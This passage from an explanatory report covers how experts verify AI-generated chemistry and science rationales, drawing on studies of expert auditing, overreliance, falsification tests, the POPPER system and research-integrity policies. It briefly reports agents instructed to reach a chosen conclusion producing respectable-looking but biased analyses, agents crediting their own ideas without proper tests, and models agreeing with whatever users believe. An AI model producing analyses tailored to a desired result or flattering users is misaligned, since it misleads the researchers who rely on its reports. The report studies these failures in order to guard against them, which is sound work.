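The mix of claims also makes overall accuracy hard to interpret. The design called for one supported claim to four unsupported ones, and the final counts, 23 supported and 120 unsupported, are closer to one to five. Someone who marked every claim unsupported would have scored 120/143, or 84%, which is better than the specialists managed alone or after the first audit. They weren't following that strategy, so their lower scores don't mean they had no skill. Working alone in round 0, they caught between 64 of the 120 planted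 errors (53%), if they got all 23 supported claims right, and 87 (73%), if they got all 23 wrong. After the last audit they made only 13 mistakes in total, so they caught at least 107 errors, or 89%. Growing suspicion could explain part of this increase, because anyone who rejects more claims catches more errors, but it can't explain all of it, because their overall accuracy reached 91% and rejecting every claim would have given 84%.

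The specialists also saw the same claims again in each round, and no comparison group looked again without an agent's evidence. Some of the rise may therefore come from a second look. The results of the first audit help a little here. The percentages that Huang and colleagues report correspond to these counts:

| Specialist at first | Agent | Specialist after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
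| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The specialists gave up a wrong answer in 32 of 40 cases when the agent was right, but a correct one in only 4 of 23 cases when it was wrong, so they weren't simply deferring to it. The agent's evidence may have helped them, but a more careful second look could produce a similar pattern. A study could separate these explanations by telling some specialists only that another reviewer disagrees and showing others that reviewer's evidence as well.

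The last row shows that a mistake shared by the specialist and the agent goes unnoticed, because a claim comes up for audit only when the agent disputes the current verdict. Better evidence alone won't fix this. For example, if a chemist and a model both treat triethylamine as suitable for every acyl chloride, its use with the fragile isoxazole compound will go unchallenged.

### When a rationale helps the reviewer

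In the first audit, the agent alone was right on 104 of the hidden claims, the specialists alone on 87, and the specialists with the agent's evidence on 115. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a model together do better than either alone. It is less common than one might hope. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations produce it only to the extent that they let people verify the answer.

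Their main example is a maze that a model says can be solved. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the model or solve the maze themselves. If the model draws the path, the person can trace it and know within seconds whether it works. This check can confirm the model's claim but not refute it, because a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists. Likewise, a chemist who refutes the reason given for triethylamine hasn't shown that triethylamine is a bad choice.

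With perfect checking, the gain is easy to calculate. If the model is right with probability *a*, and the person working alone is right with probability *h*, the person can accept every correct answer and solve the rest unaided:

team accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) · *h*

This assumes that the cases the model gets wrong are no harder for the reviewer than the others. A model that is right only 10% of the time would then raise a reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 82%, and one that is right 70% of the time would raise it from 60% to 88% for a weaker reviewer. In the DeepFact audit, the specialist or the model (or both) was right on 127 of the 143 claims, so perfect auditing would have given 89% accuracy, compared with the 80% the specialists reached.

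Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, a person working with the model did better than either alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did as well when they saw only the model's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published. Most of the 24 also involved predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, that people couldn't verify from the information given, however good the explanation was.

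The HCl rationale only partly meets this standard, because a chemist can use it to verify the need for a base but not the choice of triethylamine. Fok and Weld discuss a similar problem, in which a maze has three exits and the model names the nearest. They predict that drawing only the path to that exit won't help much, because the person still has to work out the other two paths, but that drawing all three would help. Nobody had tested this prediction, but it is another reason to keep the template's field for the closest alternative.

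An explanation that people can't use to check the answer may do harm, because it tends to raise their trust whether or not the answer is right. Several of the studies that Fok and Weld review found this effect, called overreliance, and one found it regardless of the explanation's quality. The effect can be worse when people see the explanation before forming their own view, because they start from the model's answer and adjust too little. People can also make the opposite mistake. For example, a chemist who spots the wrong intermediate in the HATU rationale described earlier might reject HATU, even though it was a reasonable reagent.

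### How researchers check when nobody asks them to

Unlike the DeepFact specialists, who were paid to check, researchers in ordinary work decide for themselves whether to do so. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 researchers (11 PhD students and 5 postdocs) spend half an hour on a task they had already planned to do with a language model. The participants thought aloud and didn't know the study was about verification.

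Six of them put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, a protocol or a dataset. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that this need may never arise. The delay is more serious in a laboratory, because the group may run the reaction long before anyone writes it up.

Six participants also noticed inaccuracies and accepted them. One saw that a summary had named the wrong version of a model and decided that it "kind of doesn't matter". Ignoring the error may have been a sensible use of time, but a small error can be a sign of a larger one. It can also invalidate a line of reasoning, as a single misplaced atom does in the synthesis examples below.

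A successful check could also make people less careful. One participant, who had received false quotations before, looked up a quotation in the source, found it and then didn't check the next two. One correct quotation is weak evidence that the next is correct, particularly when the system has produced false ones before.

Participants who knew a topic well noticed small discrepancies and investigated them, while newcomers often checked nothing. But familiar names and concepts also reassured people. Responses often opened by repeating the question and listed sources with fitting titles, which made the responses look more relevant than they were. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this an illusion of relevance. A chemist might see it in a rationale that begins by restating that the substrate is fragile and then cites precedents for robust ones.

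Some of the participants' checks failed. One participant asked the model three times for sources and received invented references. Others searched a paper for the model's wording and found nothing, because the model had paraphrased it. The study shows that expert review can range from a full audit to a glance. It can't establish how common each habit is, because it was small, included no synthetic chemists and could record only the decisions that participants voiced.

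### Chemists' ratings of rationales

Chemists have also graded a model's reasons directly. In *Atom-anchored LLMs speak Chemistry*, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed 63 ways of taking apart five drug-like molecules, each with a named reaction and a rationale. The chemist who had made each molecule in the laboratory judged the proposals for it.

| Judgement | Share of the 63 proposals |
|---|---|
| The site is a plausible place to break the molecule | 90.5% |
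| The named reaction is correct | 85.7% |
| The step is feasible in a laboratory | 77.8% |
| The chemical reasoning is correct | 73.0% |
| The step matches one the chemists had used | 25.4% |

These shares correspond to 49 feasible steps and 46 steps with correct reasoning, so between 3 and 17 of the feasible steps had faulty reasoning. A reviewer who approves a step hasn't necessarily approved the reasoning behind it, so a review form needs separate boxes for the step and the reasoning.

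Most errors began with a misread structure. One of the targets, LEI-515, has a nitrogen atom and a chlorine atom attached to the same ring. The model proposed adding the chlorine last, because the nitrogen would direct it to the para position, directly opposite on the ring. The general rule is sound, but in LEI-515 the chlorine is at the meta position, one carbon closer to the nitrogen, so the reaction would put it in the wrong place. A chemist can spot this error from a drawing, and so can a program if the rationale states the position in a form it can read. Automating the check would leave the chemist more time for problems that only a chemist can spot.

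One such problem is the omission of an expected step, which the chemists noticed for four of the five molecules. In one kind of case, the model proposed a palladium-catalysed coupling where an expert would have preferred a simpler substitution. The earlier checks would not reveal these omissions, because they test only what the rationale contains.

Only one chemist rated each molecule, so the ratings don't show how much chemists would disagree, and nobody ran the steps that the chemists called feasible. The syntheses had already been published, so the model may have seen them in training. The raters did know their molecules unusually well, and a chemist new to a target may catch fewer errors.

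### What chemists changed before going to the bench

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReTRACE*, tested two of a model's proposals in the laboratory. ReTRACE is an agent that plans multi-step syntheses using chemistry software. When it runs on GPT-6.2 Astra, its first-choice route passes an automatic audit for 97.9% of 190 test molecules. The audit combines fixed structural checks with a model judge. A researcher trained in synthetic chemistry reviewed 59 routes and agreed with the audit on 57. This agreement is encouraging, but the routes covered only six molecules and the review wasn't blind, so the audit's verdicts may have influenced the reviewer.

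For the two laboratory syntheses, chemists revised the proposed routes first.

| Target | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Protected a carboxylic acid as a *tert*-butyl ester | The free acid could compete with the phenol in the phosphorylation step |
| C1 | Moved a Suzuki coupling, which joins two carbon fragments, from late in the route to the first step | The crowded late-stage molecule would couple poorly, and its phosphate bond might break |
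| C1 | Replaced the amide coupling reagent TBTU with HATU | None given |
| C2 | Started from an amine with a protecting group | The free amine could cause side reactions, and the protected one was easier to obtain |
| C2 | Used a different sugar donor | Practical experience |

Both syntheses then worked. The seven main steps to C1 gave yields between 52% and 89%, which multiply to an overall yield of about 6%. The overall yield for C2 was about 29%. Xie and colleagues state that the two cases don't estimate how often the system would succeed on its own. They also don't report trying either original route, so it's unclear which changes were necessary. A group that wants to know what its experts contribute could run a disputed step both as the system proposed it and as the experts revised it, when the materials are cheap.

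The changes to C1 illustrate what a specialist adds. Every reaction type was reasonable, and a structural check would have found the acid and the phenol. The chemists added their judgment of how seriously the two would compete and how much a crowded molecule would slow the coupling. The C2 route needed less revision, and its core reactions and their order stayed largely the same.

### Where models most need an expert

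Protocol changes call for the same kind of judgement. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Protocol*, built 149 tasks from changes that scientists had made to published biology protocols during real experiments. A model receives the original protocol and a scientist's question, and has to work out the change and its effects on later steps. At least two scientists with PhDs and bench experience reviewed each task. A model judge then gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each item on a checklist, and the score is

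score = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / (2 Σ *wᵢ*)

where *sᵢ* is the number of points for item *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight. Suppose three items have weights of 5, 3 and 2. An answer that fully covers the first, half covers the second and misses the third scores (10 + 3 + 0)/20, or 65%.

Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% on average, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Asking repeatedly helped, but even the best of ten answers from Opus 5 received only about three quarters of the credit. Someone would also have to recognise which of the ten was best.

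Sivakumar and colleagues judge from the failures that models did relatively well at reasoning from experimental results to a conclusion, but worse on questions that depend on tacit knowledge. This is what an experienced scientist knows from practice but seldom writes down, such as which of several possible causes is most likely. The reliance on tacit knowledge probably explains the weaker results in troubleshooting and adapting procedures, although this is an informal reading of the failures and was not tested separately. It fits the ReTRACE revisions, where the only reason given for one change was "practical experience".

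The results are more useful for deciding what an expert should check first than for estimating how much of the missing 40% an expert would supply. If time is short, a biologist should look at the choice of workaround before the dilution arithmetic. The expert's share is hard to estimate because no human experts attempted the tasks, which Sivakumar and colleagues had selected to be hard, and the checklists rely on what one scientist did when others might have chosen differently. Scores also depend on the judge. On 20 tasks, replacing GPT-5.6 Terra with Claude Opus 5 as the judge raised scores by 5.7 points on average and Opus 5's own score by 10.6. The models also couldn't ask the scientist questions, which they could do in normal use, and newer models may do better.

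### A review procedure

These findings suggest a sequence of steps that a group can follow when a recommendation is worth a specialist's time. Who has to sign off is a separate decision.

1. Give the reviewer the reactants, the goal and the constraints, but not the recommendation. The reviewer writes down a base, a solvent and the likeliest cause of failure.
2. Show the model's choice among its closest competitors, in random order and with the evidence for each. In the running example, these are triethylamine, DIPEA and a second equivalent of benzylamine. The reviewer ranks them.
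3. Reveal the model's choice and its rationale. The reviewer marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved, and notes the evidence.
4. Where the reviewer and the model disagree, compare the evidence on both sides before settling the point.
5. Record the first judgement, the final one and the reason for any change.

Making a first judgement gives the reviewer a chance to disagree with the model. A reviewer who starts from the model's answer may never find a disagreement to audit. The first judgement doesn't have to be better than the model's, since even specialists make many mistakes: those in the DeepFact study were wrong on 39% of the hidden claims when they worked alone. Fok and Weld note that methods like this, which make people think before they accept an answer, take time and effort and can be unpopular. A group will probably want to save the full sequence for recommendations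 where a mistake would have serious consequences.

A group can use the record from step 5 to build its own version of the DeepFact table. If reviewers often drop a correct judgement after reading a rationale, the rationales are persuading them without helping them. The group needs enough cases to judge this, since one failed reaction doesn't show that the approval was a mistake. Fok and Weld give the example of a loan adviser who gives the same advice on two identical applications, one of which later ends in default. They recommend judging a reviewer's decision to rely on the model by what the reviewer could know, not by how the result turned out.

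A second reviewer helps only if they work independently. In a pilot for DeepFact, second reviewers from slightly different specialities often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without improving accuracy. A researcher who trained language models by reinforcement learning was slower and made more mistakes on a report about retrieval, although outsiders would call both the same field. So a chemist who mostly makes peptides may not be the right person to review a palladium coupling. Reviewers' attention also faded over long sessions, which is a reason to review a few rationales at a time.

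### Estimating the errors that reviewers missed

A group can find out how much its reviewers miss by planting errors, as Huang and colleagues did. Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors across a batch of rationales. The reviewers catch 12 of them, and also find 9 real errors. They caught 12/20 of the planted errors, or 60%. If real errors are equally hard to spot, the 9 are about 60% of the real ones:

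estimated real errors = real errors found × (errors planted / planted errors caught) = 9 × 20/12 = 15

About six real errors would then remain in rationales that the reviewers had approved.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate, since catching 12 of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%. That would put the total number of real errors between roughly 12 and 23. The assumption that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones can matter even more. If reviewers spot real errors only half as often, the total is 30, and 21 remain. It is easy to make planted errors too obvious, so the best source is real mistakes that the group has caught in earlier rationales, such as a swapped citation, a misplaced chlorine or a precedent wrongly extended to a fragile substrate. Planting several kinds of error will also show which kinds the reviewers tend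 to miss.

False alarms matter with human reviewers as they do with model judges, so the batch also needs plenty of claims that the group knows to be sound. For the same reason, someone has to confirm that the 9 real errors are errors before they enter the formula. One score that accounts for both kinds of mistake is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of planted errors caught + share of sound claims accepted)

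A reviewer who rejects every claim has a balanced accuracy of 50%, regardless of how many claims are true or false. On the DeepFact claims, the same reviewer would have had an ordinary accuracy of 84%.

Reviewers should know that the batch contains planted errors, but not where they are. The colleague who planted them keeps a list and removes them all before the recommendations reach the laboratory. No planted error should be dangerous if it is missed, so a false statement about which reagents are safe to mix is never a suitable test.

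## Designing an experiment that could refute the rationale

Suppose the reviewers approve the recommendation and the group runs the reaction with triethylamine, which gives a 95% yield. The procedure works, but that is hardly evidence for the reason behind it, because a chemist would expect the same yield if triethylamine only made the reaction faster. ReTRACE's two laboratory syntheses likewise reached their targets without testing the agent's reasons for each step. A 20% yield would be just as ambiguous, because the HCl claim could still be true and damp benzoyl chloride could have lowered the yield. To test the reason, the group needs an experiment that should turn out differently if the reason is wrong.

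### Refutable claims and hidden assumptions

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957) that people can find confirmations of almost any theory if they look for them. For example, the psychologist Alfred Adler traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. His theory could explain equally well a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child, so neither case was evidence for it. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that stars near the sun would appear slightly shifted during an eclipse, so photographs that showed no shift would have refuted it. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain observations, and that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a serious attempt to refute the theory.

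Like Adler's theory, a rationale can be made to fit any result. "Triethylamine promotes clean conversion" fits a 95% yield, but someone can also reconcile it with a 40% yield by blaming a difficult substrate. "Without another base, the yield can't pass 50%" rules out a result that a chemist could test for in a day. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarises the philosopher Deborah Mayo's view that a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have detected a flaw if one existed.

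The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (English translation, 1954) that a physicist can never test one hypothesis alone, only a whole group of them. A failed prediction shows that at least one member of the group is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in *Five Duhemian Theses*, 1975). Duhem thought testing was simpler in sciences that mathematical theory had not yet reached. Measuring an amide yield is fairly simple, but it still depends on assumptions about reagent purity, the seal on the vial and how the chemist measures the product.

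### The steps, with benzylamine

1. State what the rationale forbids. If a base is necessary to capture HCl, equal amounts of benzoyl chloride and benzylamine with nothing else added can't give more than 50% of the amide.
2. Name a rival account that explains the procedure's success equally well. Here, the rival is that the base only speeds up the reaction.
3. Find an observation on which the two accounts differ. Without added base, the yield should stop near 50% if the HCl account is right, and pass 50% in time if the rival is.
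4. Fix the thresholds before the run. The group might measure the yield after 1, 4 and 24 hours. A final yield of 40–55% that has barely moved since the fourth hour supports the HCl account, a yield above 65% counts against it, and anything else is undecided.
5. List the other assumptions behind the prediction, with a check for each.
6. Run the test beside a control that has 1.2 equivalents of triethylamine and is otherwise identical.

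The ceiling exists because the HCl converts part of the benzylamine into a salt, benzylammonium chloride. LibreTexts' *Reactions of Acyl Chlorides with Primary Amines* describes a similar reaction, in which ethanoyl chloride and ethylamine give a white solid containing both the amide and the amine's salt. The chemist can therefore also look for the salt, which should account for about half the benzylamine.

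Step 2 takes the most imagination, and asking several models for rivals helps only modestly. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 12 models from four providers proposed new hypotheses based on published papers. By the paper's measure of diversity, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas on materials science papers, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6. A chemist should therefore add at least one rival that no model suggested.

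The control in step 6 is useful only if the base is the sole difference. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, points out that an agent that changes several things at once and credits its own idea with the improvement hasn't tested the idea. Agents also tend to skip the earlier steps. Ríos-García and colleagues found that 53% of their traces contained hypotheses with no experiment designed to test them. The planning agent that Takahara and Mizoguchi used for comparison spent 83% of its steps on tests, but had no tool for recording how they changed its beliefs. The group should therefore write down the prediction and the thresholds itself, starting from the template's field for a refuting observation.

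### What could spoil the test

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Effect on the yield without base | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCl stays in the mixture | The salt gives up HCl and becomes free amine again | Can pass 50% | Closed vial; test the gas above the liquid for acid |
| The two reactants are in equal amounts | With 1.2 equivalents of amine, the ceiling is 60% | Can pass 50% | Weigh both and check their purity |
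| No base gets in before the measurement | Washing with aqueous base frees the amine while benzoyl chloride is still there | Can pass 50% | Measure the amide before washing |
| The benzoyl chloride is dry | Water destroys some of it and releases more acid | Falls below 50% | The control should reach about 90% |
| The reaction has finished | A slow reaction may be passing through 50% | Near 50% by accident | Compare the three time points |

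Escaping gas is the most misleading of these faults, because it can make a true rationale look false. In a cold, closed vial, nearly all the HCl ends up in the salt. But the salt forms reversibly, so if the chemist heats the mixture or blows nitrogen over it, HCl leaves as gas and the freed benzylamine reacts with the remaining benzoyl chloride. The yield might then reach 80% with no added base. The triethylamine control wouldn't reveal the problem, since it would give a high yield anyway. Pressure can build up in a closed vial, but working at a small scale limits the risk, since a reaction with 0.2 millimoles of each reactant can release at most about 5 mL of gas.

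Writing the list in advance also makes it harder to explain away a failed prediction. Popper warned that people can always rescue a refuted theory by adding an assumption afterwards, though this makes the theory less testable. If the yield reaches 80% and the model's new explanation is that some HCl escaped, the group can repeat the run in a better vial and test for gas. If the yield passes 65% again and no gas has escaped, escaping HCl can't explain the result.

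Even a clear pass supports only the need for a base. The choice of triethylamine requires a separate comparison.

### What each result would be worth

Suppose the group considers the two accounts equally likely at first. It judges that the yield would stop in the agreed range with probability 0.9 if the HCl account is right and 0.2 if the base only speeds up the reaction. If the yield does stop there, the probability of the HCl account becomes

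0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82

or 82%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11%. The numbers are illustrative, and a chemist who trusts the textbooks would start well above 50%. A second pass would raise 82% to 95%, but only if the two runs don't share a fault such as the same damp bottle.

The same calculation shows how a weak assumption makes the test less informative. If the HCl account is right but there is a one-in-three chance that enough gas escapes to push the yield out of the range, the 0.9 drops to 0.6, while the 0.2 stays roughly the same.

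| | Gas stays in | Gas may escape |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the HCl account if the yield stops near 50% | 82% | 75% |
| Probability if it doesn't | 11% | 33% |
| Expected information | 0.40 bits | 0.12 bits |

The last row gives the average reduction in uncertainty, where completely settling a question with even odds provides one bit. A doubtful seal removes about two-thirds of the information the test would provide, mostly by weakening its power to refute the rationale. Repeating the successful procedure with triethylamine would provide no information on this question, because both accounts predict the same yield.

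A group that asks a model for the 0.9 and the 0.2 has good reason to check the answers. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of related biology experiments and asked for the probability that a hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones more often than not, but their stated probabilities were no more accurate overall, within the margin of error, than answering 50% every time. All the models also changed their estimates too much after each new result. The worst, an untrained open model, changed them about eight times as much as the outcomes justified.

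Language models also had trouble choosing a good experiment. When Igoe and colleagues let models pick one of 16 experiments, the best choices by prompted models gained 0.062 bits on average, compared with 0.023 for random choices. A program that calculated the expected information, using a model trained to give accurate probabilities, gained 0.155. Those gains were measured with a model closely related to the trained one, which may favour the program. On a more direct measure, belief in the correct answer, the program did only slightly better than Opus 5. The general approach still suits a laboratory, which can write down the likelihoods for two or three candidate experiments and compare them. It should also try less favourable numbers, because with likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.4, a pass would raise a probability of 50% to only 64%.

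### POPPER: a sequence of automated tests

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system named after Popper that designs and runs tests on existing data. For the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein, POPPER works like this:

1. A design agent proposes a measurable consequence. It sees the names of the columns in each dataset but none of the values, so it can't choose a test because it knows the result.
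2. Another model scores how strongly the test bears on the hypothesis, and the system discards weak proposals.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis. It reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Here the null is that ZAP70 has no such effect.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value, multiplies it by the earlier ones, and either stops or designs another test.

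The conversion is

e = κ · p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1

and the published example implies κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5/√p. If the null is true, each e-value averages at most 1 whatever the earlier results were, and so does the running product. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 10 at most one time in ten. POPPER therefore declares a hypothesis validated when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the false-positive rate it will tolerate. For α = 0.1, the threshold is 10. The system can stop after any test or add another without exceeding that rate, whereas repeating an ordinary test until it succeeds produces false positives. The price is a stricter standard for single results, since one test alone needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less.

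| Round | Test for ZAP70 | p | e = 0.5/√p | Published running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical contact with proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Activity that varies with the pathway's genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Variants that change ZAP70's activity | No result | – | – |
| 4 | Rare variants linked to immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

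The last product is half the value calculated from the listed p-values. Counting the failed third round as p = 1 would remove the difference, and the product exceeds 10 either way.

In each round, POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, so it doesn't expose the hypothesis of interest to refutation in quite the way Popper wanted. A bad result lowers the product, but this leaves the hypothesis unvalidated rather than refuted. A group that wants to challenge the HCl rationale should run an experiment that could show the 50% ceiling to be false.

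The guarantee also depends on the tests being relevant. If ZAP70 has no effect on interleukin-2, every null the system tests must also be true. Round 2 may break this rule. T cells, a type of immune cell, use ZAP70 and make interleukin-2, so tissues with more T cells could have more of both even if neither affected the other. The relevance checker is supposed to catch such cases, but it rated about 85% of sampled proposals as strongly relevant, while human raters gave that rating to 77%.

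In tests with α = 0.1, POPPER wrongly validated 8–10% of false hypotheses and correctly validated 58–64% of true ones. Removing the relevance checker raised the error rate on the interleukin-2 questions from 8% to 34%, and combining p-values with the older Fisher's method gave 26%. These results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet; with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error rate was 78%, so the statistical method offers little protection when the agents design or run the tests badly. Huang, Jin and colleagues made the false hypotheses by shuffling columns of real data, which also breaks many misleading correlations, so the error rate could be higher on unshuffled data.

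They also compared POPPER with nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, who each worked on two of 18 interleukin-2 hypotheses. Accuracy was similar, and POPPER was 9.7 times faster. The comparison included only nine true and nine false hypotheses, so it could easily have missed a substantial difference. It also covered only data analysis, and six of the nine participants had never done a wet-lab experiment.

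Among 128 failed runs, the most common problem was a misinterpreted p-value (35.9%), followed by tests that couldn't effectively address the hypothesis (28.1%). This fits a warning in *Autonomous Research Agents* that software can now compute p-values automatically but can't reliably decide whether a test is appropriate.

Even with a 10% error rate, more than 10% of validated hypotheses can be false. Suppose a group submits 200 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, and POPPER validates 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. The validated set then contains 12 true hypotheses and 18 false ones. Huang, Jin and colleagues warn of this and suggest stricter procedures for large batches.

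### Adversarial experiments

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, worry that agents make favourable analyses too easy to produce. They gave two agents data from the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no association. Both succeeded. For every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood, the first agent reported 0.045 fewer points on a 27-point depression scale (p = 0.0006), and the second reported 0.005 more points (p = 0.855).

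The results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060 and includes the first agent's estimate. Fa and Culjak also steered the analyses, for example by having the second agent leave out the survey's weights, so the demonstration doesn't show what agents do without such instructions. It does show that someone who wants a particular conclusion can get a respectable-looking analysis for it, and that a reader who saw only one report couldn't tell this had happened.

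Fa and Culjak propose a falsification-first standard for claims that rest on data analysis. Each claim should come with a record of attempts to refute it, including tests of alternative explanations and checks that would fail if the result came from bias or an arbitrary choice. Researchers used to skip such checks because they took time, but an agent that can produce an analysis quickly can also run the checks quickly. Fa and Culjak suggest that journals require a runnable version of each analysis and encourage reviewers to use agents to look for flaws in it.

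For the spreadsheet of 96 amide reactions, an agent could check whether triethylamine went into the wells with the easiest amines, or whether its lead depends on a few wells. These checks might overturn the conclusion, but they can't fully replace new measurements. If the chemist always used triethylamine with easy amines, no reanalysis can separate the effect of the base from that of the amines, so someone has to run the same amines with each base. Fa and Culjak make this point about POPPER, whose tests so far only reanalyse existing data. They want agents to design experiments that distinguish between explanations, and they treat unconfirmed results as hypotheses.

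An agent that tries to refute its own analysis may miss the same faults it missed when producing it, and a long list of weak objections can look like rigour. The group can test the agent by giving it a few analyses with known faults, as the group would when testing a model judge.

### Records that others need

The experiments so far test a claim about chemistry. Developers often also claim that the model reasoned its way to the answer. A company might announce, for example, that its model worked out the role of HCl by itself. This second claim needs different evidence. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that many reports of this kind aren't scientific in Popper's sense because outsiders lack the means to refute them.

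| What is missing | Why it matters in the HCl case |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts, including earlier chats | The chemist may have mentioned the acid in a prompt |
| Failed attempts | The model may have given 19 other reasons first |
| A fixed model version | An update may change the answer before anyone repeats the test |
| Searchable training data | The model may have repeated a textbook |
| A comparison without AI | The chemist might have reached the same answer as quickly |

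Mossel's example is a study in which Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao applied an AI system to 67 research problems. Mossel praises the choice of problems and the time limit and does not dispute the mathematics, but objects that the report omitted the full history of prompts and failures.

The formal proposal requires the training code, searchable training data, the model itself and the complete transcript, a standard few commercial models could meet. That seems too strict as a general condition for refutability, because a group can test a closed model on unpublished reactions. If the model's explanations fail on those reactions, that counts against the claim that it can reason about them. Searchable training data would still be better evidence of whether a particular idea was new.

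A laboratory can meet the more practical demands by saving every prompt and answer, recording the exact model version and keeping the results for rationales that fail. Readers need those failures even to judge the chemistry. If a group tests 20 false rationales and each has a 0.2 chance of passing, about four will pass, and a report on only those four would look impressive.

Bisht and colleagues propose a public repository in which AI systems register each hypothesis before any simulation or automated experiment. Registration could be an automatic step in the software. It would show if a threshold was changed after the result was known, and it would preserve failures that journals seldom publish. But a system could register thousands of hypotheses and advertise only the few that succeed, so readers also need to know the total number registered.

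### When the test costs too much

Attacking an analysis may take almost no effort, but chemistry experiments take time and materials. Bisht and colleagues note that a synthesis attempt can take months and that its result needs interpretation before it counts as evidence. The benzylamine test takes about a day, but a group that needs only one batch of the amide can skip the test because it will add a base whatever the result. The test becomes worthwhile when the reason will guide later decisions, such as whether to omit the base for 200 other amides. If a day's test has a one-in-five chance of preventing ten days of wasted work, it saves two days of work on average, twice the time it takes.

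Testing a rationale can be dangerous when the rationale concerns a hazard. If a model recommends slow addition at 0 °C to prevent a runaway reaction, nobody should test that reason by adding everything at once at room temperature. Even the benzylamine run needs dilution and cooling, since LibreTexts describes the reaction of ethanoyl chloride with cold, concentrated ethylamine as violent. A specialist can instead measure the heat released by a few milligrams of the reaction mixture in a calorimeter and calculate what would happen in a larger flask. The group can also search accident reports and records of past runs.

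Other tests are too slow, such as storing a reagent in a freezer for two years to check that it stays active that long. Researchers can instead store samples at higher temperatures and extrapolate, but this assumes that the same process spoils the reagent at every temperature.

Each substitute adds an assumption to the group of hypotheses that, as Duhem argued, an experiment tests together. This makes a failure harder to interpret and a pass weaker evidence. When no safe and affordable substitute exists, the researchers should record the reason as untested and keep any precaution that depends on it.

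## Who should check what

Suppose a doctoral student asks a company's model for reaction conditions, a technician runs the reaction, and their supervisor publishes the result. If the model's rationale is wrong, each of them may have assumed that someone else had checked it. Research-integrity rules partly settle who should have checked it, mainly for the published paper.

### What the research rules assign

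The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) reached their fourth edition in October. These non-binding guidelines have separate recommendations for researchers, research organisations and funders, and now mention AI agents. In the May edition, the Commission asks researchers to "remain ultimately responsible for scientific output" and to check every reference, including whether the model summarised it correctly. It asks organisations to train researchers in verifying output, to analyse the limitations of the tools and, where possible, to run tools that they govern themselves. It also warns that models are black boxes and may agree with whatever the user seems to believe. It suggests cross-validation as a remedy, but doesn't make anyone responsible for measuring how easily a particular model is swayed.

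Journal editors make authors responsible for checking. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* holds humans ultimately responsible for the accuracy of anything they produce with AI. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* bars authors from citing AI-generated material as a primary source, so a chemist would have to cite the textbook, rather than the model's rationale, as evidence that HCl forms. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023) holds authors fully responsible even for the parts an AI tool produced, because the tool can't take responsibility for the work.

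The publisher Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* requires authors who use AI in the research itself to describe it in the Methods section, with the model's name and version. They should also keep a record of any AI use in writing the paper, which may include prompts, outputs and evidence of how they reviewed them. The research funder Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* requires applicants to declare substantive help from AI, such as developing a hypothesis, and to remove false information. It also requires their organisations to give guidance. The policy covers applications but not the laboratory work that follows.

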